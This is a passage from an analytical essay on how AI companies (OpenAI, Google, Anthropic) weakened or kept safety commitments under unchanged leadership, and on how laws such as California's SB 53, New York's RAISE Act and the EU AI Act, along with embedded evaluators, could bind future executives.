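OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three kinds of ability that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. Fortune (2025) reported that the company no longer had to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, though it could still choose to.

The more general change was a clause about competitors. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

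The condition about overall risk may be easy to meet. If a rival already sells a model that helps people attack computer networks, OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little, and a third company can then say the same. Each release might look harmless compared with what is already on sale, but together they make dangerous help cheaper and easier to find. The last condition sets a minimum, but that minimum depends on the least careful competitor. The public admission is the most useful of the four conditions because it would tell outsiders when OpenAI had used the clause.

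The clause resembles the exception in Anthropic's footnote from six months earlier. Both allowed a company to lower a demanding standard if a rival was careless. Anthropic's 2026 policy instead sets a lower standard, which the company promises to raise if its rivals are careful or far behind.

Sam Altman was chief executive before and after OpenAI's revision, so this is a second case of a company weakening its commitments without changing its chief executive. It is less clear than Anthropic's, because several of OpenAI's safety leaders had left by then and the team that ran the framework had no head. The departed leaders might have resisted the clause, but they could not have removed the competitive pressure it describes.

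### Google's limits on weapons and surveillance

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a project that used AI to analyse military drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it had ruled out. Demis Hassabis announced the new principles in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out any specific use.

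Pichai ran Google both when it promised to limit the use of its AI in weapons and surveillance and when it withdrew that promise. Hassabis, who co-signed the announcement of the withdrawal, had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind. OpenAI, a competitor, had already removed a blanket ban on military uses from its own rules in January 2024. Google may have changed its mind on the merits, as many people did about defence technology after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Hassabis and Manyika cited international rivalry, which explains a wish to help democratic governments better than it explains dropping the limit on surveillance.

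### Costly choices that leaders kept to

A year later, in February 2026, Anthropic refused to give up limits on much the same uses. The US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Amodei would not lift restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other government contractors. Anthropic's leaders kept these limits despite the serious commercial danger, in the same month that they dropped the company's pledge to pause.

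The refusal may have brought in some customers. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, according to Atlas Daily. But Amodei could not have counted on that, and downloads by the public would do little to make up for losing the government and its suppliers as customers.

Anthropic also had its first models of the Claude Mythos class in February but offered them only to selected partners until June, when it began selling them generally. The partners used them to find and fix weaknesses in their computer systems before attackers could exploit them. In a reply to Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, reproduced in Mowshowitz's newsletter, Amodei wrote that the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

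Commercial motives explain a slow launch of Mythos better than they explain Anthropic giving up four months of sales while it was competing for every large customer. A limited release saves computing power when a company is short of it, and warning that a product is too powerful to sell is effective advertising. The new scaling policy probably did not require the delay, because Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in the February rewrite.

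Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed decisions that troubled him, including the new scaling policy, $500 billion in deals for computing power, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei answered by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made. Besides Mythos and the military dispute, he cited its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and filters against biological weapons so strict that they block legitimate biologists. He wrote that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser filters. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some items on Calvin's list better, including the draft bill, but defended the new scaling policy as necessary flexibility.

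Amodei was listing his own company's sacrifices and gave no revenue figures for them. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly and doesn't suspect a scheme, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Nobody can say how many months of delayed sales would outweigh a withdrawn promise, so the two lists are hard to weigh against each other. They do suggest that leaders can't be neatly divided into those who keep safety commitments and those who don't.

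Leaders seem more willing to accept a loss when they can decide when it ends. Anthropic kept commitments whose losses it could control, such as the restricted release of Mythos, which it could end whenever it judged its safeguards good enough. It dropped its old pledge to pause, which had no time limit and whose losses depended on what rivals did in the meantime.

Anthropic made another such choice in November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and would wait 14 days after training such a model before using it in research on later ones (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). A six-week delay would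 use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. His company had agreed earlier in the year that it could pause even when its policy did not require it, and it was now doing so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as calling the delays costly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share price rose on the news, so investors did not seem to mind. They may have believed that a serious accident would hurt the company more than a six-week delay, or that rivals were slowing down as well. OpenAI had paused some of its own training and shelved a finished model that autumn. The founders' votes would have protected the decision from angry shareholders, but few shareholders seemed angry.

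Amodei paused because he thought it right, not because a commitment required it, so a later chief executive who disagreed could decline to pause without breaking a promise. Under the old pledge, that person would at least have had to explain why the promise no longer applied.

### What the cases can and cannot show

The table includes cases from AI companies. It also includes two from other industries, because so few AI companies have changed their leaders. The middle column refers to founders and chief executives.

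| Case | Leaders replaced? | Commitment weakened? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | No | Yes, for future models |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | No, but several safety leaders had left | Yes, if a rival is careless |
| Google's limits on weapons and surveillance, 2025 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research, 2023–24 | No | Yes, OpenAI never kept it |
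| xAI's public-benefit status, 2024 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's limits on military use, 2026 | No | No |
| Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, 2026 | No | No |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No | No |
| Etsy's certification, 2017 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben & Jerry's social mission, 2000–2021 | Yes | No, though its owner later overrode it |
| Google DeepMind since August 2026 | Yes | Too early to tell |

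The upper rows show that a company can weaken a commitment without changing its leaders, so keeping the founders is not enough to preserve its commitments. Changing leaders could still make a difference. A successor at Anthropic might have dropped the pledge two years earlier, or accepted the Department of War's terms.

The table doesn't show a rate either, because it also leaves out promises that companies kept quietly. Two of the "No" entries in the last column, Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, were decisions made at the time, not tests of earlier promises. The rows also overlap, since six of the eight rows in which nobody was replaced are about Anthropic or OpenAI.

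Even a fair sample of this size would be weak evidence about the effect of replacing founders. Five of the eight commitments weakened under unchanged leaders. If three AI companies replaced their founders next year, and each successor had the same five-in-eight chance of weakening a commitment as the founders, all three would do so about 24% of the time (0.625³).

Timing also makes the cause hard to identify. Most of the weakening happened between 2024 and 2026, when the race became more expensive, the US government turned against regulation, and companies learned that their tests were less reliable than they had thought. Competition fits all the AI cases in the table, but these other changes also fit to some extent. The companies' public reasoning best separates the two explanations, and three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, referred to rivals when they changed their rules.

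### Laws that bind whoever is in charge

If both founders and successors loosen their own rules, a law has an advantage over any arrangement inside a company, because it also applies to the next chief executive. But most of the new laws on frontier AI copy the companies' frameworks, so they have some of the same weaknesses.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A new chief executive could therefore lawfully weaken the rules by explaining why, but could not leave the old rules on the website and ignore them. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, while the three-month delay in the earlier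 example would cost $6 billion, or 6,000 times as much.

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If only the compliance document counts under the law, Anthropic can rewrite its better-known policy without owing the state any explanation, although it did publish its reasons in February. Calvin complained that the legal document contains no binding rules about models used inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, read the two documents as a sign that a company will write one version for the law and another "for real". One argument for having both is that a company that risks a fine for every missed goal will set easy goals, so a voluntary policy can be more ambitious.

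New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have directly limited any leader's decisions by forbidding companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated that ban out of the final law, which is much closer to California's. Companies must publish their rules and report serious incidents quickly, but the law does not stop them from rewriting those rules.

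Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, which can reveal that a company has broken its own framework. Outsiders would otherwise learn this only from a leak or a lawsuit. But auditors who measure a company against its own rules will find nothing wrong if it weakened those rules beforehand. The audits therefore make quietly neglecting a commitment harder than openly rewriting it.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own frameworks say. A code of practice describes one way to comply, and companies that sign it must also keep a safety framework and explain changes to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.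 A fine of 3% on the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

A chief executive who cut safeguards too far would therefore break European law, even after rewriting the company's policy and publishing good reasons for the change. But the Act does not define exactly how much risk is too much, so a company could lower its standards somewhat before the Commission objected. The Commission has not yet shown how strictly it will use its powers.

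| Law | Can a company weaken its own framework? |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, with similar duties to publish |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, but auditors check whether it follows the framework it has |
| EU AI Act | Only as long as it still reduces serious risks enough to satisfy the Commission |

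Governments can also change these laws. The federal bill that Anthropic drafted would have replaced significant parts of the state rules. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements, including risk assessments, testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further. This would prevent a successor from using a weaker federal law to avoid state requirements.

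### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. They promised to supervise themselves and work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord has no legal force. A new chief executive who withdrew might annoy the president, but a future president might not care.

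Anthropic had already offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI made the same offer. In October, Anthropic gave access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic may not veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing what was removed.

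SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes its review. Before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Mowshowitz concluded that the promise of employee-like access had not been fully kept. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives reviewers who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially, which removes part of that problem.

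METR can't stop a release or a change of policy, but it can tell the public when Anthropic's conduct falls short of its published rules, and it may learn of a problem before it becomes an incident. SB 53 achieves less because it depends largely on what companies report about themselves. But Anthropic granted METR's access voluntarily, and later management could reduce it. For now, the main protection is that METR's staff would notice at once and could make the change public. Amodei included embedded evaluators among the five elements of his proposed law, which would take the decision about access away from him and his successors.
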